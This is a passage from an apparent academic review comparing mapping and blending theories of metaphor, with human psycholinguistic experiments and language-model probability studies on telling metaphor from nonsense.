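3. A surgeon is supposed to keep the patient alive.
4. So this surgeon does his job badly.

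Only the step from 1 to 2 is mapping. The rest is ordinary reasoning about surgeons, within the target domain. Gentner adds that mapping makes differences between things that play the same role in the two domains more noticeable. The butcher's goal and the surgeon's goal play the same role, so comparing the two jobs would draw attention to the conflict that Grady and colleagues place in the blend.

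This reply shows that a new property doesn't prove that the hearer built a new scene, but it depends on a convenient description of butchers. Few people asked to list facts about butchers would mention that they don't try to keep the body alive. That fact is worth stating only when one is already thinking about surgery. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter's complaint about ready-made descriptions in Gentner's program therefore applies to this reply too.

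Grady and colleagues give another example that is harder for mapping theory to explain. A political commentator wrote that, with the Republicans Trent Lott and Newt Gingrich leading the two houses of Congress, a list to the right could destabilize the ship of state. Congressional leaders can push a country's policies to the right, but two men cannot make a real ship lean, and a helmsman's opinions don't affect its balance. The cause of the ship's lean therefore comes from the target, whereas a plain mapping runs only from source to target.

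A mapping theorist could answer that readers treat "ship of state", "at the helm" and "the right" as separate stock phrases and never picture a ship with two politicians weighing it down. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence beyond the sentence itself of what readers imagine.

Fauconnier and Lakoff (2009), in *On metaphor and blending*, call it a mistake to treat blending and conceptual metaphor theory as competing views. Grady and colleagues also think the two are compatible, because stored metaphors supply the raw material for new blends. For example, English speakers already associate happiness with brightness, as in "a sunny smile". Someone who hears of a "thousand-kilowatt smile" can combine that association with what she knows about electricity. This view is plausible, but it reconciles blending only with Lakoff's stored mappings. It leaves open whether Gentner's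 account is enough without blending.

### "A heart of gold" under both accounts

The two accounts of "she has a heart of gold" turn out to be very similar:

| | Mapping | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| What corresponds | Her character and gold | Her heart and a gold object, fused into one thing |
| What the hearer takes from gold | Worth and purity | Worth and purity |
| What the hearer ignores about gold | Hardness, coldness, market price | Hardness, coldness, market price |
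| What the hearer ignores about the heart | Nothing, once "heart" means character | That it is a living muscle |
| Result | A character of great worth | A woman with a precious heart, which stands for her character |

The kindness in "heart of gold" need not be an emergent property, even though neither gold nor the organ is kind, because the figurative sense of "heart" already covers sympathy. Gold adds that the heart is of the best quality, and an excellent capacity for sympathy is kindness. People also use the phrase for someone gruff whose good nature is not obvious. This meaning doesn't require emergence either, since gold is hidden in the ground and the heart in the chest.

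The "heart of gold" metaphor has no equivalent of the butcher in the operating room, because its meaning doesn't depend on a conflict between gold and the purpose of a heart. A literal gold heart couldn't pump blood, so the woman would be dead. A blending theorist has to explain why hearers ignore this emergent property of the scene but not the danger the butcher poses to the patient.

Neither account fully explains how hearers choose which properties to carry over. "A heart of stone" describes a person as hard and cold. Gold is also hard and cold to the touch, but "a heart of gold" draws on its worth instead. The hearer has to know which property matters in each phrase, and saying that projection is selective describes this choice without explaining it.

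The phrase can also be extended without blending. An interview in *Semantics and Cognition* (Fauconnier, Leitão de Almeida and Lisboa Júnior, 2020) discusses an example from the linguist Eve Sweetser: if the Île de la Cité is the heart of Paris, the Seine is its aorta. Fauconnier treats the sentence as an instruction to continue a mapping from the body to the city. "If she has a heart of gold, her brother's is gold-plated" works in a similar way, through a proportional analogy: gold plate is to solid gold as a show of kindness is to kindness.

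Blending is more useful for explaining "she has a heart of gold, and her brothers keep pawning it" than for explaining "heart of gold" alone. The full sentence suggests that the brothers live off her generosity and that she forgives them every time, since they could not keep pawning the heart unless she kept getting it back. A hearer can follow this most easily by imagining one odd scene in which a living woman's heart goes in and out of a pawnshop. "Heart of gold" alone needs no such scene, because a hearer can understand it by mapping or, more likely, by remembering what it means.

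### Where "blended rather than mapped" comes from

Wijesiriwardene and colleagues nevertheless use "heart of gold" to illustrate their claim that the domains of a metaphor are "blended rather than mapped". They cite a handbook chapter by the psychologist Keith Holyoak for this claim, rather than Fauconnier and Turner. The chapter, *Analogy and Relational Reasoning* (2012), is the successor to his 2005 chapter *Analogy*.

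In the 2005 chapter, Holyoak wrote that the two domains are "often blended rather than simply mapped". His example was "the idea blossomed", in which a word from the source domain, plants, directly describes the target, an idea. The reader has to separate the domains because the wording blends them, whereas a proportional analogy keeps its four terms apart and shows which domain each belongs to.

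Holyoak said in the same passage that a mapping connects the source and the target, so he didn't mean that metaphors lack one. He mentioned Fauconnier and Turner separately, with a different kind of example, an imaginary race between a modern catamaran and a clipper that had sailed the same route more than a century earlier. The 2023 version leaves out "often" and "simply", which turns a qualified remark about wording into a general contrast between two mental processes.

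The contrast between mapping and blending would be wrong even on Fauconnier and Turner's theory, because a blend depends on a mapping between its two inputs. Holyoak's weaker point does apply to "heart of gold", where a word for a metal directly describes a heart. That point supports the idea that metaphors leave more for the reader to work out than four-term analogies do, but it gives no reason to think that a system able to map domains would lack another ability that metaphor requires.

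### Criticisms of the theory

The psychologist Raymond Gibbs, in *Making good psychology out of blending theory* (2001), objected that blending has no central hypothesis that an experiment could test. In his view it is a framework with many possible hypotheses, and other theories explain the same examples equally well. He also doubted that analysing finished sentences can reveal how people understand language. Most of the evidence for blending comes from such analyses, including the one of a surgeon called a butcher.

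David Ritchie (2004), in *Lost in "Conceptual Space"*, argued that four spaces are often more than an example needs. One example he disputed was Fauconnier and Turner's riddle about a monk who climbs a mountain from dawn to sunset and, some days later, walks down the same path from dawn to sunset. Is there a place that he passes at the same time of day on both walks? Fauconnier and Turner's solution is to imagine both walks happening on one day, so that the monk must meet himself. The meeting is an emergent property of the blend. But someone could also solve the riddle by plotting his height against the time of day for each walk and seeing that the two lines must cross. The blend is an elegant solution, but solving the riddle isn't evidence that a person used it.

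One complaint about blending theory is that it explains too much. The riddle, for example, involves blending but isn't a metaphor. *Metaphor, Metonymy, and Binding* (Turner and Fauconnier, 1998) describes blending as a basic mental operation used in many areas of thought and action. If nearly all thinking involves blending, we learn little about metaphor by saying that it does too.

Fauconnier and Turner do propose limits on what makes a good blend. Grady and colleagues list five main principles:

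- **Integration:** the blend should form a coherent scene.
- **Web:** the scene should stay connected to its inputs, so that events in it imply events in them.
- **Unpacking:** a hearer should be able to reconstruct the inputs from the blend.
- **Topology:** elements should keep the relations that their counterparts have in the inputs.
- **Good reason:** everything in the blend should have a meaning.

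These principles can conflict, and Grady and colleagues say that each blend satisfies them to varying degrees. Without a rule for weighing them, it is hard to say which blends the theory rules out. "His longitude was a rented tuxedo", the senseless sentence from the earlier sections, is a useful test. It is easy to imagine a man who rents a longitude for the evening, wears it to a party and has to return it by noon. The scene is coherent, and a hearer can easily take it apart again. But it fails on the principles of web and good reason, because most of what happens in it implies nothing about where the man really is. The theory therefore gives grounds for rejecting the sentence, but only with a judgment about relevance, which the mapping theories also needed.

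In *Challenges to Blending Theory*, Turner (2013) agrees with critics that blending theory is incomplete and calls it more a framework for research than a theory. He says the evidence so far comes mostly from finding patterns in one set of examples, such as grammatical constructions, and checking whether they hold in others. He also argues that people's unawareness of blending is not evidence against it, since they are equally unaware of the work their brains do in vision.

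The comparison with vision answers an objection from introspection, but it does not provide the predictions Gibbs demands. Checking new examples tests the theory only if some could fail, and a flexible enough scheme can describe almost anything as a blend. Turner mentions more promising work in which he and Mathew McCubbins tested which patterns of blending people find easier to handle. But he doubts that anyone can program the process, because he thinks no algorithm determines the result from the inputs.

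### Testing for emergent properties

The idea of an emergent property is easier to test than the theory as a whole. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, give it a formal definition. If u and v are the two inputs, a blend has three groups of properties:

blend = (properties from u) ∪ (properties from v) ∪ Δ

Δ (delta) contains every emergent property of the blend, meaning every property that a reader would not infer from either u or v. When a surgeon is called a butcher, the surgeon's incompetence is emergent, because neither being a surgeon nor being a butcher suggests it. The worth in "heart of gold" isn't emergent, because it comes from gold.

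Schapiro and colleagues built a benchmark called KOMBINE around this definition. It gives a language model or a person two unrelated things, chosen at random from well-known entries in the database Wikidata. The participant states an abstract description that fits both, which serves as the generic space, then invents a blend and lists its properties. Each property has a tag showing whether it comes from one input, the other, both or neither.

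For example, given the economist Adam Smith and bacteria, Claude Opus 4.5 described both as systems of independent agents whose local signals produce order without central control. It invented a "market colony", which took its division of labour from Smith and its coordination through local signals from both inputs. The model labelled two properties as emergent: the colony evolves its rules of exchange, and its practices spread by contagion.

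The current version of the study covers 35 models, including some released in 2026, and 75 people recruited online. They also had to link pairs of things by a chain of facts and to find analogies between them. The table shows how often their answers were valid:

| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Link the two by a chain of facts | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Find an analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Find a blend | 43.4% | 12.8% |

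Blending was the hardest task for both groups, but GPT-5.6 Sol found valid blends 64.8% of the time and valid analogies 55.4% of the time. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that analogies are easier because they describe one thing using a structure that another already has, whereas a blend needs a new description that fits both.

The models usually failed at finding that shared description. For example, when asked to blend photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate structure whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which fits bread but not photosynthesis. When a model did find a valid description, it produced a coherent blend 97.1% of the time. The main difficulty was therefore finding what the two inputs have in common, a step that mapping theories also require.

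The inventions were also less varied than the tags suggest. A property can be absent from both inputs and still be an obvious addition. Of the concepts that models invented by blending, 37.3% shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair, compared with 2.6% of those invented by analogy. When asked to blend opera and documentary film, two models independently invented an opera that uses archival footage and takes its melodies from recorded speech.

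The gap between models and people should be treated with some caution. A panel of three language models scored the blends, and it agreed with human judges 75% of the time on the items where the panel was unanimous. Skipped items counted as failures, and people who write or invent things for a living might do better than online volunteers. Even so, models scored higher than people on all three tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can handle mappings but not blends.

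In an earlier test, *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, Song and colleagues (2025) used more ordinary phrases, such as "peeled apple". A peeled apple is white, although neither "peeled" nor "apple" suggests white. The models they tested had difficulty producing phrases with such emergent properties. KOMBINE uses newer models and a different task, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much models have improved.

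Neither test can distinguish blending from mapping. The surgeon's incompetence counts as emergent under the formal definition, but it also follows from the four steps of the mapping theorist's reply, which combine a fact about butchers with a fact about surgeons. The tag marks a property as new but doesn't show how anyone arrived at it. Schapiro and colleagues treat analogy and blending as overlapping processes and say that building a blend involves mapping.

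KOMBINE also reports that at least one model found a valid blend for every pair of things in the test, although the researchers had chosen the pairs at random. This makes it hard to use blending to separate metaphor from nonsense. A system inventive enough to blend photosynthesis with bread can probably blend longitude with a tuxedo, but that would not make the sentence about the man's longitude any more meaningful to people who hear it.

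## Experiments with people: metaphor against analogy and against nonsense

In theories of both mapping and blending, the hearer's last step is to judge whether a comparison is worth making. Psychologists study that judgment by collecting ratings, timing answers and recording brain activity. Their results provide the human standard for language models. That standard is below a perfect score because people reject some good metaphors and accept some sentences that researchers wrote as nonsense.

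### Metaphors and their matching analogies

Ichien and Holyoak compared metaphors with analogies made from the same words. They began with 20 proportional analogies between distant domains. The four terms of such an analogy can appear in four valid orders, and each order yields a metaphor of Aristotle's form, "A is the C of B":

| Analogy | Matching metaphor |
|---|---|
| amnesia : memory :: eraser : pencil | Amnesia is an eraser of memory |
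| eraser : pencil :: amnesia : memory | An eraser is the amnesia of a pencil |
| memory : amnesia :: pencil : eraser | Memory is the pencil of amnesia |
| pencil : eraser :: memory : amnesia | A pencil is the memory of an eraser |

Only the first metaphor is any good. Ichien and Holyoak call the second odd at best and the other two virtually meaningless.

In their first experiment, 202 people recruited online rated metaphors and analogies on a seven-point scale. Some of the expressions were based on invalid analogies, such as "a pocket is ash of a fireplace". People preferred the valid expressions in both forms, and on average they rated valid analogies above valid metaphors. The best-rated metaphor from each set scored about as well as its matching analogy, averaging 5.24 against 5.27, so the overall gap came from the weaker metaphors. For example, "a constellation is a flock of a star"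 scored 5.32 and "a star is a goose of a constellation" only 3.39, while the two matching analogies scored 5.69 and 5.35.

The second experiment tested production. Participants received four shuffled words and arranged them in a frame with blanks. Only 4 of the 24 possible arrangements were valid, so random answers would be valid 17% of the time. Ichien and Holyoak ran three versions with about 100 people each:

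| Version | Valid metaphors | Valid analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Make the most meaningful expression | 64% | 83% |
| Make the best metaphor or analogy | 60% | 78% |
| The same, with three blanks in both frames | 58% | 69% |

The gap was smallest in the third version, where the analogy became a question ending in "is to what?" and had no more blanks than the metaphor, so part of the analogies' advantage probably came from the format. People again produced the best metaphors at least as often as the matching analogies.

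People also agreed more about which order to use for metaphors than for analogies. Ichien and Holyoak measured this with entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is the share of valid answers that used order x. Entropy is low when most people choose the same order and high when they choose each order about equally often. It was between 0.87 and 0.94 for metaphors and between 1.12 and 1.19 for analogies.

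In the third experiment, 300 people completed expressions by choosing one of four words. One metaphor was "a polygraph is a thermometer of ____", with the options "honesty", "technology", "weather" and "cotton". The matching analogy was "a thermometer is to temperature, just as a polygraph is to ____". People chose correctly 68% of the time for metaphors and 76% for analogies. Most mistakes were words like "technology", which goes with polygraphs but doesn't complete the comparison.

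This was the only task in which the best metaphors were harder than their analogies. Ichien and Holyoak point out that the analogy includes the word "temperature" and the metaphor omits it, which may explain the difference. On this evidence, a good metaphor is no harder to recognise or produce than an analogy, but it is harder to complete when its wording contains less information.

Ichien and Holyoak also looked for the properties that make one order better than another. A separate group of people judged which of the four words in each set was the most general and which the least. Good metaphors tended to have a target more specific than both its domain and the source, as amnesia is more specific than memory. People also preferred a domain that was more widely known than the target. Concreteness, which conceptual metaphor theory emphasises, made no consistent difference. Ichien and Holyoak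 call these preferences pragmatic constraints, because the hearer has to learn something about the target from a metaphor, while an analogy in a test only has to be valid. They think the effect of generality supports the category view, since a general word is better suited to naming a category.

The evidence for these constraints is stronger in production than in the ratings. In all three production versions, the differences in generalness reliably distinguished metaphors from analogies. In the ratings, generalness predicted how good a metaphor seemed, but the formal tests did not show that it mattered more for metaphors than for analogies. The results are also limited to 20 English word sets and one sentence form, and "heart of gold" has a different form.

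### Preschoolers and adults judging nonsense

*Preschoolers’ Comprehension of Functional Metaphors* (Zhu et al., 2024) tested whether four- and five-year-olds can distinguish nonsense from metaphors based on what things do rather than how they look. In the third experiment, 24 children with an average age of 5.3 years heard pairs of statements such as "Roofs are hats" and "Roofs are scissors" and said which was better. They chose the metaphor 76.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was large (d = 1.25), meaning that the average score was 1.25 standard deviations above chance.

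At the end, each child was asked to explain how the two things in one chosen statement were alike. Half of the children (12) named a shared function or structure, for example that a hat is on top of the head and a roof is on top of the house. These children had chosen the metaphor 85% of the time. Another eight gave irrelevant answers, such as "I like strawberries and I like going to the pool". They had chosen the metaphor 62.5% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. The children who could explain the likeness were not significantly older than the others, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect of age.

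A child could also pass this test by rejecting the scissors without understanding the hats, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Their first experiment avoids the problem because its 128 children judged eight metaphors and eight nonsense statements one at a time, calling each "smart" or "silly". Some heard metaphors ("Clouds are sponges") and others similes ("Clouds are like sponges"), which made no difference to their answers. It did make a difference to 64 adults who took the same test:

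| Group | Called metaphors or similes "smart" | Called nonsense "silly" |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 children | 54% | 59% |
| The 33 children who explained a shared function | 63% | 70% |
| 32 adults who heard metaphors | 79% | 93% |
| 32 adults who heard similes | 92% | 94% |

As a group, the children distinguished the two kinds of statement only slightly, and their 54% for metaphors was not reliably above chance. Those who could explain the likeness again did best. In a further experiment, 48 children chose between two explanations of each metaphor, and they picked the one based on function about 70% of the time. For example, they tended to say that clouds are sponges because both give water rather than because both are fluffy.

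Four of the 32 adults who heard metaphors called every statement silly. They may have understood "clouds are sponges" perfectly well and still thought it a silly thing to say. A measure called d-prime helps with this problem because it separates a judge's ability to tell two classes apart from any general leaning towards one answer. It is calculated as

d′ = z(share of metaphors accepted) − z(share of nonsense accepted)

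where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Zhu and colleagues used a simpler difference between percentages, but their group averages correspond to a d-prime of roughly 0.3 for the children, 2.3 for the adults who heard metaphors and 3.0 for those who heard similes. These are approximate values, since a proper calculation would treat each person separately. They still show that a single word, "like", can noticeably change how well adults seem to separate sense from nonsense.

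### The metaphor interference effect

Ratings give people time to reflect, so they can't show whether people notice a metaphorical meaning when they aren't looking for one. Sam Glucksberg, Patricia Gildea and Howard Bookin tested this in 1982 with a task in which metaphorical meanings could only get in the way. As Glucksberg (2003), in *The psycholinguistics of metaphor*, describes it, participants saw one sentence at a time and decided whether it was literally true or false. There were four types of sentence:

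- **Literally true:** "some fruits are apples"
- **Literally false:** "some fruits are tables"
- **Metaphor:** "some jobs are jails"
- **Scrambled metaphor:** "some jobs are butchers"

The correct answer for the last three types is "false". People took a fraction of a second longer to reject metaphors, such as the job that is a jail, than statements with no figurative meaning, such as the job that is a butcher. Someone who ignored figurative meanings would reject both equally quickly, so the delay shows that people had registered a meaning that the task gave them every reason to ignore. Glucksberg compares the delay to the Stroop effect, in which the word "red" printed in green ink slows down people naming the colour of the ink.

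Scrambling the metaphors kept the vocabulary the same, but word association could still explain the result if jobs and jails are more closely associated than jobs and butchers. Glucksberg and his colleagues therefore ran the experiment again with metaphors that people rated as good with "some" and poor with "all". "Some surgeons are butchers" slowed people down, while "all surgeons are butchers" did not. Word association can't explain this difference, because both sentences contain the same two nouns. Metaphors that were good in both forms slowed people down in both.

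The effect counts against an older theory in which people first work out the literal meaning and look for a figurative one only if the literal one fails, because this task required only the literal meaning. Glucksberg also describes an experiment by Dawn Blasko and Cynthia Connine in which people heard a phrase such as "loneliness was a desert" and then decided whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised both "isolate" and "sand" faster than the unrelated word "mustache". The figurative and literal meanings were apparently available at once, even when the metaphor was relatively unfamiliar, as long as it was apt.

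Pissani, Scholman and Demberg (2026), in *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning*, caution that the time taken to judge a whole sentence can't reveal the earliest stages of understanding. In their experiments, people read sentences word by word and chose between two continuations. After "John is an early bird so he can", they were slower and less likely to choose "attend" when the alternative was "fly", which fits a literal bird, than when it was "cry". People can therefore understand a metaphor without discarding its literal meaning, even when the phrase is as familiar as "early bird".

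### The N400 brain response

Brain recordings can follow the process more closely. The N400 is a negative change in voltage, measured at the scalp, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard reported it in 1980 for sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". It tends to be larger when a word doesn't fit its context and smaller when the reader expects the word. Researchers still disagree about whether it reflects retrieving a word's meaning or integrating that meaning with the rest of the sentence.

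Lai, Curran and Menn (2009), in *Comprehending conventional and novel metaphors*, wrote 104 sets of four sentences. All four sentences in a set ended with the same word, so differences between words could not affect the comparison. The table shows one set and the responses of the 24 people whose recordings were usable, measured from the appearance of the last word:

| Type | Example | 320–440 ms | 440–560 ms |
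|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Every soldier in the frontline was attacked | Baseline | Baseline |
| Conventional metaphor | Every point in my argument was attacked | More negative | Same as literal |
| Novel metaphor | Every second of our time was attacked | More negative | More negative |
| Anomalous | Every drop of rain was attacked | More negative | More negative |

The brain response to novel metaphors did not differ reliably from the response to anomalous sentences in either period. Yet the same people rated the novel metaphors as making clearly more sense. They took about 1.6 seconds over both kinds, compared with 1.5 for conventional metaphors and 1.4 for literal sentences. Lai and colleagues also found no reliable difference in brain response between the novel metaphors that participants had rated as sensible and those they had rated as making little or no sense.

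Some of the anomalous sentences were not very anomalous, which may have made the two kinds harder to separate. For example, a reader could easily take "The answer they gave was warm" to mean that the answer was friendly, or nearly right. The average ratings support the researchers' four categories, but they don't show that every sentence was in the right one.

Other studies found that brain responses to novel metaphors and anomalies diverge sooner. Vivien Tartter and colleagues (2002) had people read that someone's face "was contorted by an angry" frown (literal), cloud (metaphor) or map (anomaly). Responses to the literal ending diverged from the other two after 160 milliseconds, and responses to the metaphor and the anomaly diverged after 280. Lai and colleagues object that the endings were different words, which may differ in frequency, and that the literal endings were easier to predict.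 Yossi Arzouan and colleagues (2007) used pairs of Hebrew words and found that difficulty increased gradually from literal pairs such as "burning fire" to conventional metaphors such as "lucid mind" to novel ones such as "conscience storm".

These studies all found that a new metaphor is hard to process at first, and two found that it initially resembles an anomaly. Their findings differ on how long the resemblance lasts. The results of Lai and colleagues also show that a measure of processing difficulty can fail to detect a distinction that the same people make when asked.

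### What shifts the boundary

Adults make few mistakes when telling clear metaphors from clear nonsense, but many sentences fall in between. Lai and colleagues found that people rated literal sentences as making the most sense, followed by conventional metaphors, novel metaphors and anomalous sentences, with a reliable difference at each step. Glucksberg gives the example "her marriage was a filing cabinet", which people can usually interpret, but not immediately. Someone might call it nonsense after two seconds and change their mind after ten, so the boundary between metaphor and nonsense depends partly on how long people have to think.

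Familiarity brings a metaphor closer to literal language, but unfamiliar sentences are not necessarily nonsense. Jankowiak and Cieślicka (2025), in *Cross-language priming effects in bilingual novel metaphor processing*, asked bilingual speakers of Spanish and English to rate how often they encountered sentences, on a scale from 1 to 7. Anomalous sentences such as "a bug is a drawer" averaged 1.4, and novel metaphors such as "my heart is a drawer" averaged 2.4. Literal sentences such as "this piece of furniture is a drawer" averaged only 3.2, so a judge who rejected every unfamiliar sentence would also reject many literal ones.

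Context can make an odd sentence easier to understand. In a 1996 French study by Joël Pynte and colleagues, both familiar and unfamiliar metaphors produced a smaller N400 when the context suited them. A single word may be enough. Jankowiak and Cieślicka showed people a word before each sentence, for example "strength" before "motivation is an engine". Related English words reduced the N400 compared with unrelated ones, but Spanish translations of the related words did not. Related words also came before anomalous sentences, such as "tasty" before "an elbow is sugar", so a smaller response doesn't show that a sentence has become meaningful.

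People also differ from one another. Jankowiak and Cieślicka asked 44 bilinguals to decide whether each sentence was meaningful, and 12 fell below the study's threshold of 70% accuracy. Excluding such people makes the brain data easier to interpret, but it makes human judgment look more uniform than it is.

Pissani and colleagues review some of the abilities behind these differences. People with higher verbal intelligence show a larger interference effect, perhaps because they understand metaphors more automatically, while people with a larger working memory show a smaller one. Good inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant ideas, helps people read novel metaphors faster. Reasoning ability matters most for complex literary metaphors. In Pissani and colleagues' own first experiment, people with better vocabulary and working memory were more distracted by "fly" after "early bird",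 although the researchers had expected them to be less distracted. The researchers suggest that these readers may have tried to make "fly" fit as an extension of the metaphor. When they changed the distractor to "flying", which doesn't fit the grammar, these differences disappeared.

Ichien and Holyoak found that vocabulary and reasoning ability predicted success with both metaphors and analogies. People who did well on one also tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.56 in production and 0.47 in completion. But Ichien and Holyoak also cite research in which healthy older adults did worse than younger adults on analogical reasoning but as well or better on metaphors. Autistic people generally did less well than matched groups on metaphors but as well or better on analogies, though those analogy tests were non-verbal. Success with analogies therefore only moderately predicts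 success with metaphors in people, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be a better predictor in language models.

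## How probable models find metaphors and nonsense

Researchers can compare the probabilities a language model assigns to metaphors and to nonsense, without asking it a question or interpreting an answer. If metaphors regularly get higher probabilities, the model has learned some way to separate the two. It is harder to establish how the model does this, because a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to whether it makes sense.

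### Surprisal, perplexity and pseudo-log-likelihood

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, given the words before it:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a word the model is certain of has a surprisal of 0, and a word with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprisal of about 4.6. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*), so the sum of the tokens' surprisals is the negative logarithm of the sentence's probability.

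Long sentences have higher totals than short ones, so researchers often use perplexity, which is based on the average over all m tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The table works through two sentences with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token:

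| Sentence | First word | "are" | "bruises" | Total surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are bruises | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.00001 | 22.3 | 1,710 |
| Bottles are bruises | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 24.6 | 3,684 |

The last word is ten times less probable after "Bottles are", but the perplexity only about doubles, because it averages over three words. In a nine-word sentence, the same tenfold difference would raise the perplexity by less than a third. Perplexity gaps therefore depend partly on sentence length, so gaps from different test sets are hard to compare.

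BERT and similar models learn to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, so they don't produce a chain of next-word probabilities. Researchers give them a pseudo-log-likelihood instead. They hide each word in turn, record the probability of the right word given all the others, and add up the logarithms:

PLL(W) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other words in W)

For "Failures are bruises", the model would fill the blanks in "___ are bruises", "Failures ___ bruises" and "Failures are ___" in turn. If it gave the original words probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.0001, the score would be −6.9 − 0.7 − 9.2 = −16.8. Scores closer to zero mean a more plausible sentence. The result is not strictly a probability, because each word is both predicted from the others and used to predict them.

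### Early tests with BERT and RoBERTa

Pedinotti, Di Palma and colleagues (2021), in *A howling success or a working sea?*, used this score to test whether BERT could find the limits of metaphor. They collected 47 conventional and 53 creative metaphors and gave each a literal and a nonsensical partner with the same structure. Twenty English speakers rated how meaningful the 300 sentences were, from 1 to 7. The table gives average ratings and average scores for two sizes of BERT:

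| Type | Example | People | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | I can taste ginger in this cake | 5.45 | −3.01 | −3.04 |
| Conventional metaphor | Lawyers are real sharks | 4.86 | −3.62 | −3.46 |
| Creative metaphor | Laughter is the mind sneezing | 3.69 | −4.10 | −4.04 |
| Nonsense | I could almost wash victory | 2.70 | −4.96 | −4.93 |

BERT's average scores followed the same order as the human ratings. People's ratings differed reliably at every step, but for BERT only the last step, from creative metaphor to nonsense, was statistically significant, and that step matters most here. Across all the sentences, BERT's scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.5.

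The scores for metaphors and nonsense overlap a good deal, despite the difference in their averages. Pedinotti and colleagues report that "A smile is an ambassador" scored −6.02 and "A smile is a fishing man" −6.89. The metaphor scored higher than its nonsensical counterpart but well below the average for nonsense, so no single cut-off could have accepted it and rejected most of the nonsense. Comparing scores works only between sentences that are otherwise alike.

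BERT had probably seen few of the creative metaphors in training, so it is unlikely to have succeeded by remembering their exact wording. Pedinotti and colleagues suggest that it learned common patterns and extended them. For example, "the sea whispered on the sand" resembles more frequent expressions like "whispering wind". If so, BERT used regularities in how people talk about nature, roughly as conceptual metaphor theory says people do.

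Griciūtė, Tanti and Donatelli (2022), in *On the Cusp of Comprehensibility*, repeated the measurement with more sentences and with RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. They took up Irving Massey's suggestion that telling metaphor from nonsense could serve as a new Turing test. They made 200 new nonsense sentences, mostly by altering metaphors. For half of them, they moved subjects or complements from one sentence to another and picked the best results by hand. For example, "Her orders were a sharp bark" was paired with "His orders were a sharp crust". They made the rest by swapping a verb's arguments or by using software to translate a sentence into another language and back.

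The scores again fell in the expected order. On Pedinotti's sentences, RoBERTa averaged −17.8 for literal sentences, −26.4 for metaphors and −33.1 for nonsense. On the new material, the averages were −17.8, −23.5 and −30.1. These totals are on a different scale from the BERT scores above. When the researchers hid the key word in each of Pedinotti's sentences, BERT also ranked that word much lower among its guesses if the sentence was nonsense.

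Griciūtė and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to sort the sentences, showing it labelled examples and testing it on others:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Literal or nonsense | 92.5% |
| Literal or metaphor | 85.0% |
| Metaphor or nonsense | 75.0% |
| Metaphor or nonsense, larger collection | 88.0% |

For comparison, *On the cusp of comprehensibility* (Griciute, 2022), the master's thesis on the same project, reports 87% accuracy for people. This means people disagreed with the labels on about one sentence in eight. Other researchers re-rated the sentences in 2026.

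The classifier may have relied partly on cues other than sense. The larger collection added nonsense from another source, such as "Our homework buys more sky". These sentences were much less probable than the rest, averaging −44.7, so the rise from 75% to 88% may only mean that the added nonsense was easier to spot. Automatic translation can also produce clumsy phrasing. The researchers kept only about a tenth of their sentences for testing, so a few lucky answers could change the result by several percentage points.

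Griciūtė and colleagues tried to rule out vocabulary as a cue by testing a much simpler program that looks only at which words a sentence contains. It scored 22.5%, and they concluded that word counts were not enough. But guessing would score about 50%, so a score this low means that the words were informative and the program's predictions were reversed. Flipping its answers would have given 77.5%, slightly above RoBERTa's 75%. The altered metaphors probably explain this. If the program learned from the sentence about the sharp bark that "orders" and "sharp" belong to metaphors, it would call the sentence about the sharp crust a metaphor too. The low score therefore doesn't rule out vocabulary as a cue. Griciūtė and colleagues propose a better check, which is to remove the key word and see whether a classifier can still sort what is left.

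### Metaphors between literal sentences and anomalies

Boisson and colleagues extended the method to about 50 models, ranging from 60 million to 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They used three sets of sentences from psychology experiments:

- **Cardillo:** 260 pairs, such as "The murder weapon was a chainsaw" and "His editing style was a chainsaw".
- **Jankowiak:** the 120 triples that include "Failures are bruises" and "Bottles are bruises".
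- **Green:** 40 triples of four-term comparisons. "Answer is to riddle what solution is to problem" is literal, "Answer is to riddle what key is to lock" is metaphorical, and "Answer is to riddle what jersey is to number" is anomalous.

The table shows median perplexity ratios for five of the models. In the M/L columns, a value of 2 means the metaphor typically had twice the perplexity of its literal partner. The A/M columns compare the anomaly with the metaphor in the same way.

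| Model | Parameters | Jankowiak M/L | Jankowiak A/M | Green M/L | Green A/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 110 million | 5.16 | 1.19 | 2.28 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 1.59 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 0.91 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.76 | 3.80 | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| OPT | 66 billion | 1.08 | 2.15 | 2.21 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 70 billion | 1.41 | 3.02 | 2.41 | 1.33 |

In the Jankowiak set, most next-word models placed metaphors nearer to literal sentences than to anomalies, but BERT placed them nearer to anomalies. GPT-J gave the typical metaphor a lower perplexity than its literal partner. In the Green set, every model in the table placed metaphors nearer to anomalies, and two models gave the typical anomaly a slightly higher probability than the typical metaphor.

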